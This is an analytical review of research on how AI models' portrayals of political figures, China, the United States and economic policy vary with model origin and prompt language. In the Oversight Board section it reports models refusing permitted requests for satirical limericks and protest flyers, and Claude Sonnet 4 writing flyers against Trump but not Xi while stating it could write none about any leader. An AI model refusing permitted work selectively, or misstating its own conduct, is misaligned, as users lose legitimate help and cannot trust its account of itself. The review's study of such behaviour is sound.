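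The differences were clearest between Chinese models prompted in Chinese and American models prompted in English. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favourable to Chinese, Soviet, Russian and North Korean leaders. This comparison is the study's nearest equivalent to a question about trust in government, since it covers both a government's leaders and its opponents. But it shows the combined effect of prompt language and model origin, because the two groups differ in both.

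Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) released an earlier version of the study under the same title, using different models and a different list of 4,339 figures. With every model prompted in English, non-Western models gave higher ratings to figures associated with centralisation, nationalisation, economic control and supply-side economics. Western models gave higher ratings to figures associated with environmentalism and opposition to growth.

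That looks like direct evidence that origin affects how models treat economic ideas, but it is unclear how much of the result comes from Chinese models. The five entries in the non-Western group were two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, Baidu's Ernie, and the Emirati model Jais, which the researchers counted twice, with and without its standard instructions. The double counting matters because the 2026 study found that models from Arab countries differed most from the rest.

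### Models from the same country

American models also differed from one another. When prompted in English, Gemini was more favourable than the other American models to figures associated with inclusion, equity and sustainability. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty, centralised authority and economic self-reliance. Claude and GPT-4o resembled Grok, and Meta's Llama models resembled Gemini.

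These comparisons set each company's models against all the others, so one unusual model affects every result. Claude and Grok may look alike partly because both are compared with a group that includes Gemini.

In the 2024 version, Buyl and colleagues found that Western models differed from one another on several economic tags. Gemini gave higher ratings to opponents of growth, while the other Western models gave higher ratings to supporters of nationalisation and protectionism. Claude was relatively favourable to figures associated with centralisation, law and order, and the military. OpenAI's models were relatively favourable to supporters of centralisation and critics of the welfare state. The contrast a researcher finds between the United States and China could therefore depend on which model represents the United States.

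The Chinese models, prompted in Chinese, differed on other issues. Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was more favourable to those associated with economic strategy and central planning. Qwen also leaned more towards the United States and Europe, and Wenxiaoyan more towards China and Russia, though only compared with the other Chinese models.

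Buyl and colleagues suggest a commercial explanation: Baidu aims its model at Chinese users, while Alibaba may want Qwen to beat Western models on international leaderboards. This is plausible, but the study's four Chinese models are too few to test it well.

### Why origin and language are hard to separate

The researchers prompted each model only in languages that it officially supports. Most Chinese, Russian and Arab models support English and one other language, so the regional averages contain different mixtures of languages. The following shares come from the paper's list of supported languages, with the Israeli model Jamba counted as Western:

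| Origin | Models | Combinations of model and language | Share in English, French or Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western countries | 10 | 46 | 65% |
| China | 4 | 12 | 50% |
| Russia | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| Arab countries | 2 | 4 | 50% |

(The list gives 68 combinations and the paper reports 77, so the shares are approximate.)

English, French and Spanish prompts produced more favourable ratings of figures associated with equality, minority rights and the environment. A larger share of the Western models' answers were in those languages, which could explain part of the apparent difference between Western models and the rest. Differences between French and Chinese prompts also partly reflect differences between companies, because ten of the 11 listed models that support French are Western and the other is Qwen, while four of the nine that support Chinese are Chinese.

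Asking the same models in both languages avoids this. In the 2024 version, 14 of the 15 models that answered in both languages moved in the same direction on the map when the prompt changed from English to Chinese (p = 0.0008), towards more favourable ratings of supply-side economics and less favourable ratings of China's critics. The models rated Jimmy Lai, the Hong Kong publisher and critic of Beijing, more favourably in English and Deng Xiaoping more favourably in Chinese. Since most of these models were Western, the language effect does not depend on the models being made by Chinese companies.

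The effect of the training corpus is harder to isolate because a company's location influences which texts it collects, which languages its model supports and which rules it applies to the output. Buyl and colleagues give the example of YandexGPT, which supports only Russian and English. Its corpus may contain a larger share of Russian text than Claude's, so the model may reflect Russian views more strongly even if its developers made no political choices.

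Prompting every model in English doesn't solve this problem, because a model may carry attitudes from Chinese or Russian documents into its English answers. The 2024 version mentions both this possibility and post-training choices. No company in the study had fully disclosed its training data, and the researchers did not try to identify the causes. Bladon (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, argues that post-training causes geopolitical bias and that the prompt language amplifies it.

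### When a model rates its own text

Each score depends on both what a model wrote about a person and how the same model rated it. Suppose two models write the same sentence about a leader who industrialised a country quickly and jailed his opponents. One may rate it "positive" because of the industrialisation, and the other "negative" because of the prisoners. The study would record a difference in how they portray the leader, although a user would read identical text. A score can also hide a slant that readers would notice, if a model treats high praise of a president as normal and rates its own flattering biography "neutral".

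Subtracting a model's average rating corrects for a judge that rates everyone too favorably, but not for one that favors only certain kinds of people. Such selective favor is itself political, and the researchers deliberately count it as part of a model's position. Their scores are therefore a reasonable measure of how models differ overall, but are less suitable for estimating how much a user's reading would change if they switched models.

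Buyl and colleagues considered having one model rate all the texts, but its own political bias would have affected every score. They also considered having every model rate every text, which could have helped separate the effects of writing and rating, but rejected this as too expensive and too complicated to analyse. A smaller version with a few hundred figures seems feasible. Each model could rate the others' descriptions, and human readers could rate some of them too.

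### Do the models reflect their creators?

The researchers compared the models' ratings with what people commonly assume about companies and countries. They did not measure any creator's ideology, survey company staff, or analyse the instructions given to the people who rate answers in post-training. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the match was fairly striking and that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation".

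Several results match those assumptions. Chinese models were unfavourable to China's critics, Russian models were relatively favourable to figures associated with Russia, and Teuken, whose developers wanted it to reflect European values, was an outlier when prompted in French and Spanish. Other results match less well. Russian models were relatively favourable to both supporters and critics of the United States. In the 2024 version, models from the French company Mistral were less favourable to supporters of the European Union than other Western models were. Claude's ratings were, surprisingly, closer to Grok's than to Gemini's.

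The word "ideology" also implies a motive. If Baidu trains its model to suit Chinese customers or comply with Chinese law, the model's ratings will lean towards Beijing whatever its engineers believe. The evidence supports the weaker claim that a model's portrayal of political figures varies with its maker and the prompt language. Buyl and colleagues avoid calling these differences bias because they think there is no neutral position to measure bias from.

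## The same questions about China and the United States, in English and in Chinese

In the study of political figures, the clearest contrast was between Chinese models prompted in Chinese and American models prompted in English. That comparison mixed the effects of origin and language. Researchers can separate them with a crossed design, in which they ask every model the same questions in both languages. This adds Chinese models prompted in English and American models prompted in Chinese.

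Comparing the same models' answers in English and Chinese measures the effect of language, while comparing Chinese and American models in the same language measures the effect of origin. The four sets of answers also show whether one effect depends on the other, for instance whether switching to Chinese changes Chinese models' answers more than American models' answers. The language effect is easier to interpret, provided the translation is sound, because the origin effect combines differences in corpus, post-training, size and much else.

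### GPT-3.5 in two languages

In an early study, *Red AI?* (2023; journal version 2024), Zhou and Zhang asked a single American model, GPT-3.5, 533 political questions in English and in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. There were 266 questions about China and 267 about the United States, with most topics taken from the human-rights reports that the two governments issue about each other. About half the questions asked for facts, such as China's Gini coefficient (a measure of income inequality), and half for judgements, such as how severe that inequality is. As a baseline, they added 184 questions about natural science, where the language should make no difference.

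The two researchers judged whether each pair of answers agreed in content. The answers agreed for 85 per cent of the science questions, 83 per cent of the questions about the United States and 73 per cent of those about China. The science figure shows how error-prone the model was. In Chinese, for example, it wrongly confirmed that China has two time zones. But random errors would not favour either country. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China in 58 of the 73 conflicting pairs about that country, while the English answer was more favourable to the United States in 22 of the 45 conflicting pairs about it, or about half.

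Most of the conflicts between the English and Chinese answers about China were over facts. When Zhou and Zhang asked whether children registered in the countryside can attend city state schools, the model answered in Chinese that they enjoy equal rights, and in English that the registration system keeps them out. Zhou and Zhang also asked whether the Chinese government can represent the will of its people, which is close to the survey item on confidence in government. The model answered yes in Chinese, but in English it answered that this is unlikely, given one-party rule and control of the media.

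Zhou and Zhang also trained a model to label the tone of each answer as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). The averages were as follows:

| Questions about | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| China | −0.56 | −0.16 |
| United States | −0.33 | −0.32 |

Zhou and Zhang described this as tolerance towards the model's "own" country, meaning the one that matches the prompt language, and strictness towards the other. The table supports this only for the questions about China. If English made the model protective of the United States, its English answers about American problems would be milder than its Chinese ones, but they are practically the same. GPT-4 gave the same pattern. Zhou and Zhang suspected that censorship of the Chinese internet and hostile English-language writing about a "China threat" had both influenced the training corpus. Either could produce the gap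 in the answers about China, so its size doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Four models and sixty issues

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) completed the design with two American models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3. All four are now well behind the leading models. To avoid choosing the issues themselves, the researchers collected 13,374 news articles, used software to group them by topic and picked 60 issues from the groups. American coverage of China supplied 30, including Xi Jinping's approach to governance, China's push for self-reliance in technology and the treatment of Uyghurs. Chinese coverage of the United States supplied the other 30, including American economic policy, gun violence and the plan to annex Greenland.

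The prompts were requests for help with writing, such as a letter to the user's boss, the outline of a report or the plot of a novel. The researchers combined 100 such templates with the 60 issues, three ways of framing each issue and two languages to make 36,000 prompts. Each model answered every prompt once, at a temperature of zero.

A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then placed each text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. Lim and Röttger chose it from six candidates after people had labelled 500 of the texts by hand. Its agreement with the human labels was about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, in both languages. A judge that scored Chinese texts more favourably could create a language effect by itself. The similar agreement makes this less likely, but the judge's errors could still lean in different directions in the two languages.

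For each combination, the table below shows the percentage of texts that were wholly or mostly favourable minus the percentage that were wholly or mostly critical, calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Origin | Chinese issues, in English | Chinese issues, in Chinese | American issues, in English | American issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
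| Llama-3.3 | United States | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen-3 | China | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

On the Chinese issues, switching from English to Chinese raised the score by 26 points for the American models and 42 for the Chinese ones, or 34 on average. The Chinese models scored 9 points higher than the American models in English and 24 higher in Chinese, or 17 on average. Language therefore had about twice as large an effect on the score as the models' origin. In English, all four models wrote more critically than favourably about China.

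On the American issues, the models' origin mattered more. The Chinese models scored 13 points lower than the American ones in English and 28 points lower in Chinese. Switching to Chinese lowered the Chinese models' scores by 9 points but raised the American models' by 6, so the average effect of language is close to zero even though every model's score changed.

Lim and Röttger conclude that Chinese prompts favour China and disfavour the United States. The American models' scores on American issues don't seem to fit that conclusion. One reason may be that several of the "American" issues are largely about China, such as cooperation between China and Russia against the United States, and a summit between China, Japan and South Korea. A text that welcomes either of these is hardly favourable to the United States, and both were among the five American issues on which language changed each American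 model's texts most.

The study's own comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, in which opposite movements don't cancel out as they do in the averages above. Averaged over the 60 issues, the divergence was 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between origins, a small but statistically significant difference (p < 0.05). Both values are low because, in every combination, about half or more of the texts were neutral.

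Whether language or the model's origin mattered more depended on the issue. Language mattered much more for Xi's approach to governance, self-reliance in technology, the handling of COVID-19 and China's role in humanitarian aid and development. On Xi's governance, GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly neutral texts in English and mostly supportive ones in Chinese. Origin mattered more for American economic policy, American influence in Latin America and the American response to natural disasters and pandemics.

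Two models per country are weak evidence for an origin effect. On Chinese issues in Chinese, the two American models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama, differed by 24 points, as much as the two countries' averages did. Lim and Röttger think different training text is a plausible cause of both effects, but they could not separate its influence from that of post-training, and they treat their results on origin as descriptive.

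### Vals AI ranks 25 models

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) is the newest large test and uses current models. Ozerov published it in October for Vals AI, a company that sells model evaluations. He asked the models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China in English, simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese (the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong), Russian and Spanish. The questions covered facts, opinions and judgements about what ought to happen. The models answered in free text, and each received a score between −1 (least pro-China) and +1 (most pro-China).

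Here is the order, from most to least pro-China:

| Places | Models |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | DeepSeek R1 (China), Qwen3.8 Max (China), Hy4 Preview (China), Kimi K3 (China), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (China), GLM-5.3 (China) |
| 7–14 | Solar Pro 4 (South Korea), Step 5 Preview (China), MiniMax M3 (China), Laguna S 2.1 (US), Ling 3.1 Flash (China), Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (US), Gemini 4 Argon (US), MiMo V2.6 Pro (China) |
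| 15–25 | Mistral Large 4 (France), Muse Wonder Full (US), Command A Plus (Canada), Claude Opus 5.5 (US), Inkling (US), Kolibri-1 (Germany), Claude Fable 5.1 (US), GPT-6 Luna (US), GPT-6.1 Sol (US), GPT-6 Astra (US), Grok 4.7 (US) |

The ten Chinese models mostly rank as more pro-China than the eleven American ones. If each Chinese model is paired with each American one, the Chinese model is the more pro-China in 106 of the 110 pairs. The Chinese models still span more than half of the list, and MiMo ranks as less pro-China than three American models. Some Chinese models also criticised Beijing outright. A smaller version of GLM-5.3 answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and cited the United Nations among its sources. A few non-Chinese models occasionally repeated official Chinese narratives.

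Most models, both American and Chinese, gave answers more favourable to China when asked in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences between languages were much larger in the Chinese models. Answers to questions in traditional Chinese were slightly less favourable than those in simplified Chinese, so the answers may depend on which Chinese-speaking public uses the script as well as on the language itself.

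Ozerov suspected that models use the language of the prompt to guess where the user is and what kind of answer the user expects. To test this, he told the models they were working inside a company in a named country. Some models were more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States, and placing it in the United States generally reduced the pro-China lean. This can happen without changing the language, so part of the language effect could come from models adapting to their assumed audience. Chinese training text could still matter, because the models must have learned somewhere what a mainland audience expects.

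### What a liberal-democratic yardstick does to the scores

Vals AI counts a response as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions, describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or sides with government authority on a question of what ought to be. It is helpful that Vals AI states this standard openly, but the standard affects how the scores should be read.

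A score of zero means that favourable and critical answers balance, but an accurate model need not score zero. For example, an accurate answer about press censorship is critical by liberal-democratic standards and pulls the score below zero. If the definition is read literally, a model that correctly confirms an official claim about economic growth would be leaning towards China.

The definition also mixes favour towards China with deference to government in general. A model that would put order before protest in any country gets a higher score, and because all the questions concern China, we can't tell from the scores whether the model would treat the US government the same way. Lim and Röttger's two sets of issues handle this better. How refusals are counted also matters, and readers of the published chart can treat them as neutral or pro-China, or leave them out. Ozerov found that DeepSeek's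 latest model often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead.

A different standard would probably change the models' order less than their positions relative to zero. A reader can accept that Qwen3.8 Max leans further towards Beijing than GPT-6 Astra without sharing liberal-democratic values, but calling either model biased depends on those values.

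### Flyers and limericks about ten governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), which compares governments rather than languages, made the news in July 2026. Euronews' headline, *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026), summarizes it loosely. The Oversight Board is a body of outside experts that rules on Meta's content decisions, and a trust set up with Meta's money funds it.

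The Board compared five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five places that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The "Western leaders" in the headline therefore include those of Japan and Taiwan. In March 2026 the researchers sent seven requests to ten models, all in English and from an Australian internet address. Each request named a leader, an office, an institution or the government as a whole. The researchers repeated each one five times and collected 13,524 usable responses.

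Two of the requests, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, were for criticism. The models refused 14 per cent of these for the permissive places and 34 per cent for the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, countries and targets, the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. With only ten countries, the margin of error is wide (2.8 to 27 times), but the direction is clear.

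The models' opinions did not follow the same pattern as their willingness to write flyers. When asked for a yes or no, models were less likely to say that users should support restrictive governments than permissive ones, but they were also less likely to say that there were good reasons to protest against restrictive governments. These results may be compatible because many of the explanations concerned safety: 57 per cent of the answers against protesting in restrictive countries mentioned "risk", compared with 12 per cent for permissive ones. There was no significant difference in whether models said a leader had done a good job.

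A model's country of origin explains little of the pattern in refusals. Both DeepSeek models refused requests to criticise restrictive governments far more often than requests to criticise permissive ones (30 and 35 per cent, against 4 and 7), but so did Google's Gemini 3 Pro (30 against 1), Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (30 against 0) and Claude Sonnet 4 (59 against 16). GPT-5.2 refused at almost the same rate for both groups, and Grok 4 Fast never refused. Claude Sonnet 4 produced every flyer requested against Donald Trump and King Charles and none against Xi Jinping, although it wrote in its refusals that it could not produce such flyers about any political leader.

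Taiwan complicates an explanation based on speech laws. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 per cent of the requests for criticism of Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other permissive places. Taiwan has no law that would account for this, so the model may have been reacting to the political sensitivity of the subject. (For several other models, the study's figures on Taiwan conflict with its overall figures.)

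The Oversight Board examined only the models' outputs and does not establish what caused the differences. It suggests that weak associations in the training data may explain some of them, but that post-training more likely explains the consistent ones. It also warns against taking the models' stated reasons at face value, even when Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king.

Origin did make a large difference to opinions about China. DeepSeek-V3 gave the answer favourable to the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its usable replies, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84 per cent. The figure was 2 per cent for Grok 4 Fast and 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Grok's answers favoured the American authorities in 3 per cent of replies and Taiwan's in 49 per cent, so a low figure for China alone is weak evidence of how a model treats governments generally. The favourable category includes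 every "no" to the question about reasons to protest, even when the reply expresses concern for the user's safety, so the DeepSeek figures partly measure caution. They don't reflect filters in DeepSeek's own app, because the researchers ran the models on an American company's cloud service with the optional content filters switched off.

### Origin and language compared

| Study | Which mattered more |
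|---|---|
| Zhou and Zhang | Language, on questions about China only; a single American model, so no test of origin |
| Lim and Röttger | Language overall and on Chinese issues; origin on many American issues |
| Ozerov | No direct comparison of sizes; origin predicts the ranking, and language matters most in Chinese models |
| Oversight Board | Origin, for opinions about China; no consistent origin effect on refusals, and no test of language |

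In the values survey, too, language counted for more than origin, although the questions there were about personal morality.

The studies disagree partly because they used different tasks. When Lim and Röttger asked DeepSeek-V3 for letters and reports in English, it wrote more critically than favourably about Chinese issues. The Oversight Board demanded yes-or-no answers, also in English, and every answer sided with the Chinese authorities. A letter about COVID-19 policy has room for good and bad points, which are hard to fit into a yes or no about joining a protest against Xi Jinping. The comparison isn't exact, because the Board tested a later version of the model.

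The choice of models also affects which factor appears to have the larger effect. If Chinese models react more strongly to language, as both Ozerov and Lim and Röttger found, a study with more Chinese models will report a larger average language effect. The most pro-China models are an exception, since a model that already favours Beijing in English can't shift much further in that direction in Chinese. The *Cross-Model Audit*, which follows up a Chinese-English audit of ChatGPT and Claude, gives DeepSeek V4 Pro as an example. It therefore places every combination of model and language on a single scale instead of comparing languages within each model.

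*Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener et al., 2025) compares language models' ratings of world leaders on a five-point scale. DeepSeek rated Xi higher than GPT-4o-mini, Grok and Mistral did, and higher still in simplified Chinese. In English, it rated him favourably on the domestic economy and international relations and slightly below neutral on human rights. It consistently rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi.

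Some studies have found that the prompt's language has little or no effect. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) reports only marginal differences when prompts about disputes between countries were machine-translated into Chinese, Russian and French. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Chinese politicians, companies and other entities even scored a little over a quarter of a standard deviation lower in Chinese than in English. These results suggest that prompting in Chinese doesn't always make models more favorable to China. They are weaker evidence against the finding that it changes how models write about Xi's governance or the Communist Party's policies, because averaging over companies and many kinds of dispute could hide such a change.

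Bladon tested seven model families before and after post-training. After post-training, five of the seven gave more pro-China answers in Chinese than in English, which could easily be chance (p = 0.45). Qwen was one of the two exceptions, probably because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. Before post-training, all seven gave more pro-China answers in Chinese, but most of the differences were small. If the direction were random, all seven would shift the same way less than 2 per cent of the time. This suggests that some of the language effect is already present after pretraining, although Bladon attributes most of the models' geopolitical bias to post-training.

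## Markets, state intervention and growth: what models say about economic policy

A model that writes favourably about Xi Jinping's governance may not favour state-owned industry or higher taxes, so researchers have tested economic policy separately. They have had models choose between slanted articles, predict the effects of policies and divide a public budget. Chinese models lean further towards the state than other models on some of these tasks but not on others.

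### Choosing between a socialist and a capitalist article

In *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) had a model write two articles for each of 1,048 headlines from a public collection of financial news, one as a socialist journalist and one as a capitalist journalist. For the headline "How to Focus in a Manic Market", the socialist article blamed the turmoil on a system that puts profit first, while the capitalist article presented it as an opportunity. The researchers then showed the same model both articles, unlabelled and in random order, and asked which it preferred. For a three-way choice, they added a neutral article, written from the headline with no slant requested.

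The table gives the percentages for the seven models. The last column, calculated from the three-way results, leaves out the neutral choices.

| Model | Origin | Two-way: socialist | Three-way: socialist / capitalist / neutral | Socialist share of slanted choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | China | 67 | 35 / 27 / 38 | 56 |
| GLM-4 | China | 59 | 45 / 28 / 27 | 62 |
| Gemma 2 | United States | 54 | 31 / 29 / 40 | 52 |
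| Ministral | France | 49 | 41 / 32 / 27 | 56 |
| Phi-4 | United States | 49 | 34 / 33 / 33 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 | United States | 47 | 27 / 39 / 33 | 41 |
| Command R | Canada | 45 | 26 / 34 / 40 | 43 |

In the two-way choice between a socialist and a capitalist article, the five models from outside China stayed within 5 percentage points of an even split. Qwen picked the socialist article twice as often as the capitalist one. GLM picked it 59 per cent of the time, which Kennedy and colleagues also describe as a strong preference, although that figure is closer to Gemma's than to Qwen's. If origin made no difference, the two Chinese models would still rank first and second for choosing the socialist article about one time in 21.

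With the neutral article added, Qwen chose it most often. When Qwen picked a slanted article, it chose the socialist one 56 per cent of the time, the same share as the French model. GLM kept its preference. Part of Qwen's apparent preference for socialism therefore came from having only two options.

The researchers also ran the test on 1,000 topics from American politics, with Democratic and Republican articles. All seven models preferred the Democratic version, at rates from 52 per cent (Command R) to 76 per cent (Phi-4). Qwen (59 per cent) and GLM (74 per cent) did not stand out as a pair.

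Each model judged only its own articles, so a model that writes better socialist prose would appear to favour socialism. The slants were also not always clear, as ten human readers who sorted articles into socialist, neutral and capitalist matched the intended slant 75 per cent of the time. Qwen and GLM leaned noticeably less when the researchers put the slant in the operator's instructions instead of the user's request, which would be surprising if the models had a fixed economic outlook. All seven models were small, and none is close to the current leading models.

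*POW* (2025), which maps the range of political positions a model will express, also places American models further to the left than Chinese ones. On its economic scale, where negative scores are left-wing, Gemini 1.0 Pro scored −6.6 by default and GPT-5-mini −6.2, while a mid-sized Qwen model scored −3.2. DeepSeek-R1 scored near the centre, but the positions it would express covered only 1 per cent of the map, so its score may reflect a reluctance to take positions more than moderate views.

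### When a wrong answer reveals a lean

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used questions whose reference answers are the results of published studies, whereas there is no correct answer to which article is preferable. It started from 10,490 findings in leading economics and finance journals, each consisting of a cause, an outcome and the direction of the effect (positive, negative, not significant or mixed).

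The researchers identified politically contested claims by asking four models (a GPT, a Claude, a Qwen and a Grok) what people with two different outlooks would expect, without showing the models the study's result. An intervention-oriented person favours government action to correct market failures, reduce inequality and expand social insurance. A market-oriented person favours market outcomes, individual responsibility and limited government. A claim counted as contested if the models' majority answers for the two outlooks differed, as they did for 1,056 of the findings. Two economics professors checked a sample of 126 classifications, and one accepted 94 per cent of them and the other 98 per cent.

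The published result matched the intervention-oriented expectation in 507 contested cases, the market-oriented one in 371, and neither in the other 178. The researchers then gave 20 models a paragraph on each study's setting, along with the cause and the outcome, and asked for the direction of the effect.

One of their examples of a contested claim is the effect of a higher minimum wage on employment. A market-oriented economist expects employers to hire less when labour costs more. An intervention-oriented one may expect better pay to raise demand or help employers fill jobs. Suppose the labels are "negative" and "positive", and that the study behind the item found a fall in employment. A model's answer then counts as follows:

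| Answer | Correct? | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Yes | – |
| Positive | No | Towards intervention |
| No effect, or mixed | No | Neither |

If the study had found a rise in employment, the answer "negative" would have been an error in the pro-market direction. A single mistake in either direction is not evidence of ideology, since the model may have misread the paragraph or lacked a relevant fact. Mistakes indicate a lean only if they are mostly in the same direction.

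Qwen3-8B's errors leaned towards state intervention. It got about 124 of the 507 intervention-type items wrong and about 166 of the 371 market-type items. Of these roughly 290 errors, about 49 more went towards intervention than towards the market. A model with the same error rate on both types would tend to make more errors towards the market, because it can err towards intervention only on the 371 items where the market-oriented expectation was right.

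Here are the results for nine of the 20 models, as percentages of correct answers. The researchers calculated the gaps before rounding.

| Model | Origin | Result fits intervention | Result fits market | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | China | 75.5 | 55.3 | +20.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | China | 67.7 | 51.2 | +16.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | China | 72.2 | 57.1 | +15.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | United States | 75.5 | 58.2 | +17.3 |
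| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 65.5 | 48.2 | +17.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 74.4 | 64.2 | +10.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | United States | 77.1 | 75.5 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | United States | 82.6 | 83.0 | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | 68.4 | 71.7 | −3.3 |

Across all 20 models, accuracy averaged 70.3 per cent when the result fitted the intervention-oriented expectation and 59.8 per cent when it fitted the market-oriented one. Seventeen models were more accurate on the intervention-oriented results. The gap was largest on health care (20 points) and welfare (15), and almost absent on trade (1). Matching items by subject and by difficulty, as rated by GPT-5-mini, only reduced the average gap from 10.5 to 9.5 points.

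The three Qwen models, the only Chinese ones in the study, had an average gap of 17 points, compared with 9 for the 17 American models. But the American group includes much more capable models, and several of the newest had almost no gap. A fairer comparison is with the four American models that were about as accurate as Qwen on uncontested claims: GPT-4o, GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3-70B. Their average gap was 14 points. That leaves a difference of 3 or 4 points, and all the Chinese models come from a single company.

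Lee and colleagues also tested two of the Qwen models before instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The gap was already 10 points for the 8B model and 11.5 for the 14B model, and tuning widened it to 20 and 16 points. So a good part of Qwen's lean was present after pretraining.

### Does the lean follow the evidence?

Economic ideology is different from error in predicting a policy's effects. Someone can support a higher minimum wage on grounds of fairness and still predict correctly that it will cost jobs, or get the prediction wrong without caring about the policy. The asymmetry in the models' errors looks like ideology, but it could also arise if the models had learned what economists usually find.

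Of the 878 matching published findings, 58 per cent favour the intervention side. When the models chose one of the two contested directions, they chose the intervention-oriented one 59.5 per cent of the time, almost the same share. A model that relies on this general pattern when unsure will do better on the intervention-type items, regardless of any political leaning.

A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Imagine a model that knows the answer to half the items and guesses the rest in the proportions found in the journals, 58 to 42:

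- Result fits intervention: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.79
- Result fits market: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.71

The 8-point gap is close to the 8.5-point average for the commercial models in the study. Guessing in this way couldn't produce a gap above 16 points, even if a model guessed every answer, so it doesn't explain Qwen's 17. But a model could reach 17 by nearly always guessing the more common direction, which would also be a crude use of evidence rather than a political preference.

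The researchers used a regression to try to rule out some of these explanations. Controlling for whether the true effect was positive or negative reduced the advantage of intervention-type items by about a tenth. This adjustment doesn't answer the objection, because it doesn't account for how often results favour intervention. The researchers acknowledge that journals may publish an unrepresentative selection of effects, so even a model that follows the literature closely could give wrong answers about the economy.

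"Wrong" also means only that the model's answer differed from one study's estimate for one setting. Economists miss many of these questions too. In *EconCausal* (2025), which presents the benchmark behind these findings, three economists each tried ten questions per task. On the first task, they scored lower than the models did on the same questions. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that only the pattern of errors, not a high error rate, can be a sign of ideology.

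Researchers can more easily check whether models follow the consensus of economists. Since 2011, a panel of leading American and European economists has rated policy statements from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) put 885 of these statements to 15 models. The models gave the panel's most common answer between 45 and 65 per cent of the time. Most models gave it more often than a typical panel member, who did so 52 per cent of the time. The models matched it less often on statements that divided the panel.

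This partly supports the objection, but after allowing for the content of the questions, Gürdal and Torul still found that 13 of the 15 models agreed more with market-oriented economists than with interventionist ones. The errors about cause and effect leaned the opposite way. Both results can be true, since one concerns predictions about particular studies and the other concerns agreement with particular people. Together, they make it hard to defend a general label such as "left-wing" or "pro-market" for these models.

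The three DeepSeek models matched the panel's most common answer in 52 to 56 per cent of cases. The American models matched it in 57 to 65 per cent, except Grok 4.1, which came last with 45 per cent. Almost all the statements came from panels of economists at American and European institutions, and a Chinese panel might have given different answers, so DeepSeek's lower scores do not necessarily mean that its economics is worse.

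### Dividing a social budget

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 to act as policy experts and divide a country's social budget. The budget was $390 billion for Spain and $1.2 trillion for Germany. The prompt listed 72 spending lines in twelve areas and described each country's main problems, such as youth unemployment in Spain and the integration of refugees in Germany. Each model produced six budgets per country.

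The table compares the models' average percentages with approximate figures for real European social spending. Where there are two numbers, the first is for Spain. The last column shows the share each area would get if every line received the same amount, calculated from the number of lines in each area.

| Area | Average of the four models | Real spending | Equal amount per line |
|---|---|---|---|
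| Pensions and older people | 15.3 / 14.1 | 40–45 | 6.9 |
| Health | 18.6 | 25–30 | 15.3 |
| Employment | 11.2 | 5–6 | 9.7 |
| Housing | 8.7 / 8.2 | 1–3 | 9.7 |
| Children and family | 5.9 | 8–10 | 8.3 |
| Migration and integration | 2.1 / 3.5 | – | 6.9 |

The models gave pensions about a third of their real share of spending and housing about four times its real share. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models reflect public debate, in which housing gets more attention than pensions. The layout of the task could also explain the gap. Housing had seven lines on the list and pensions had five, so a model that spread money fairly evenly over the lines would overspend on housing and underspend on pensions. The figures for real spending also leave almost nothing for education, one of the twelve areas the models had to fund.

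All four models received the same list, so the format can't explain the differences between them. In Spain, Claude gave pensions 25.6 per cent of the budget, DeepSeek 16.4, Grok about 11 and GPT-4o 7.9. In Germany, Claude gave them 19.7 per cent, DeepSeek 13.7, Grok about 15 and GPT-4o 8. Claude also changed its budget most between the two countries, putting pensions first in Spain and health first in Germany, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek proposed nearly the same budget for both.

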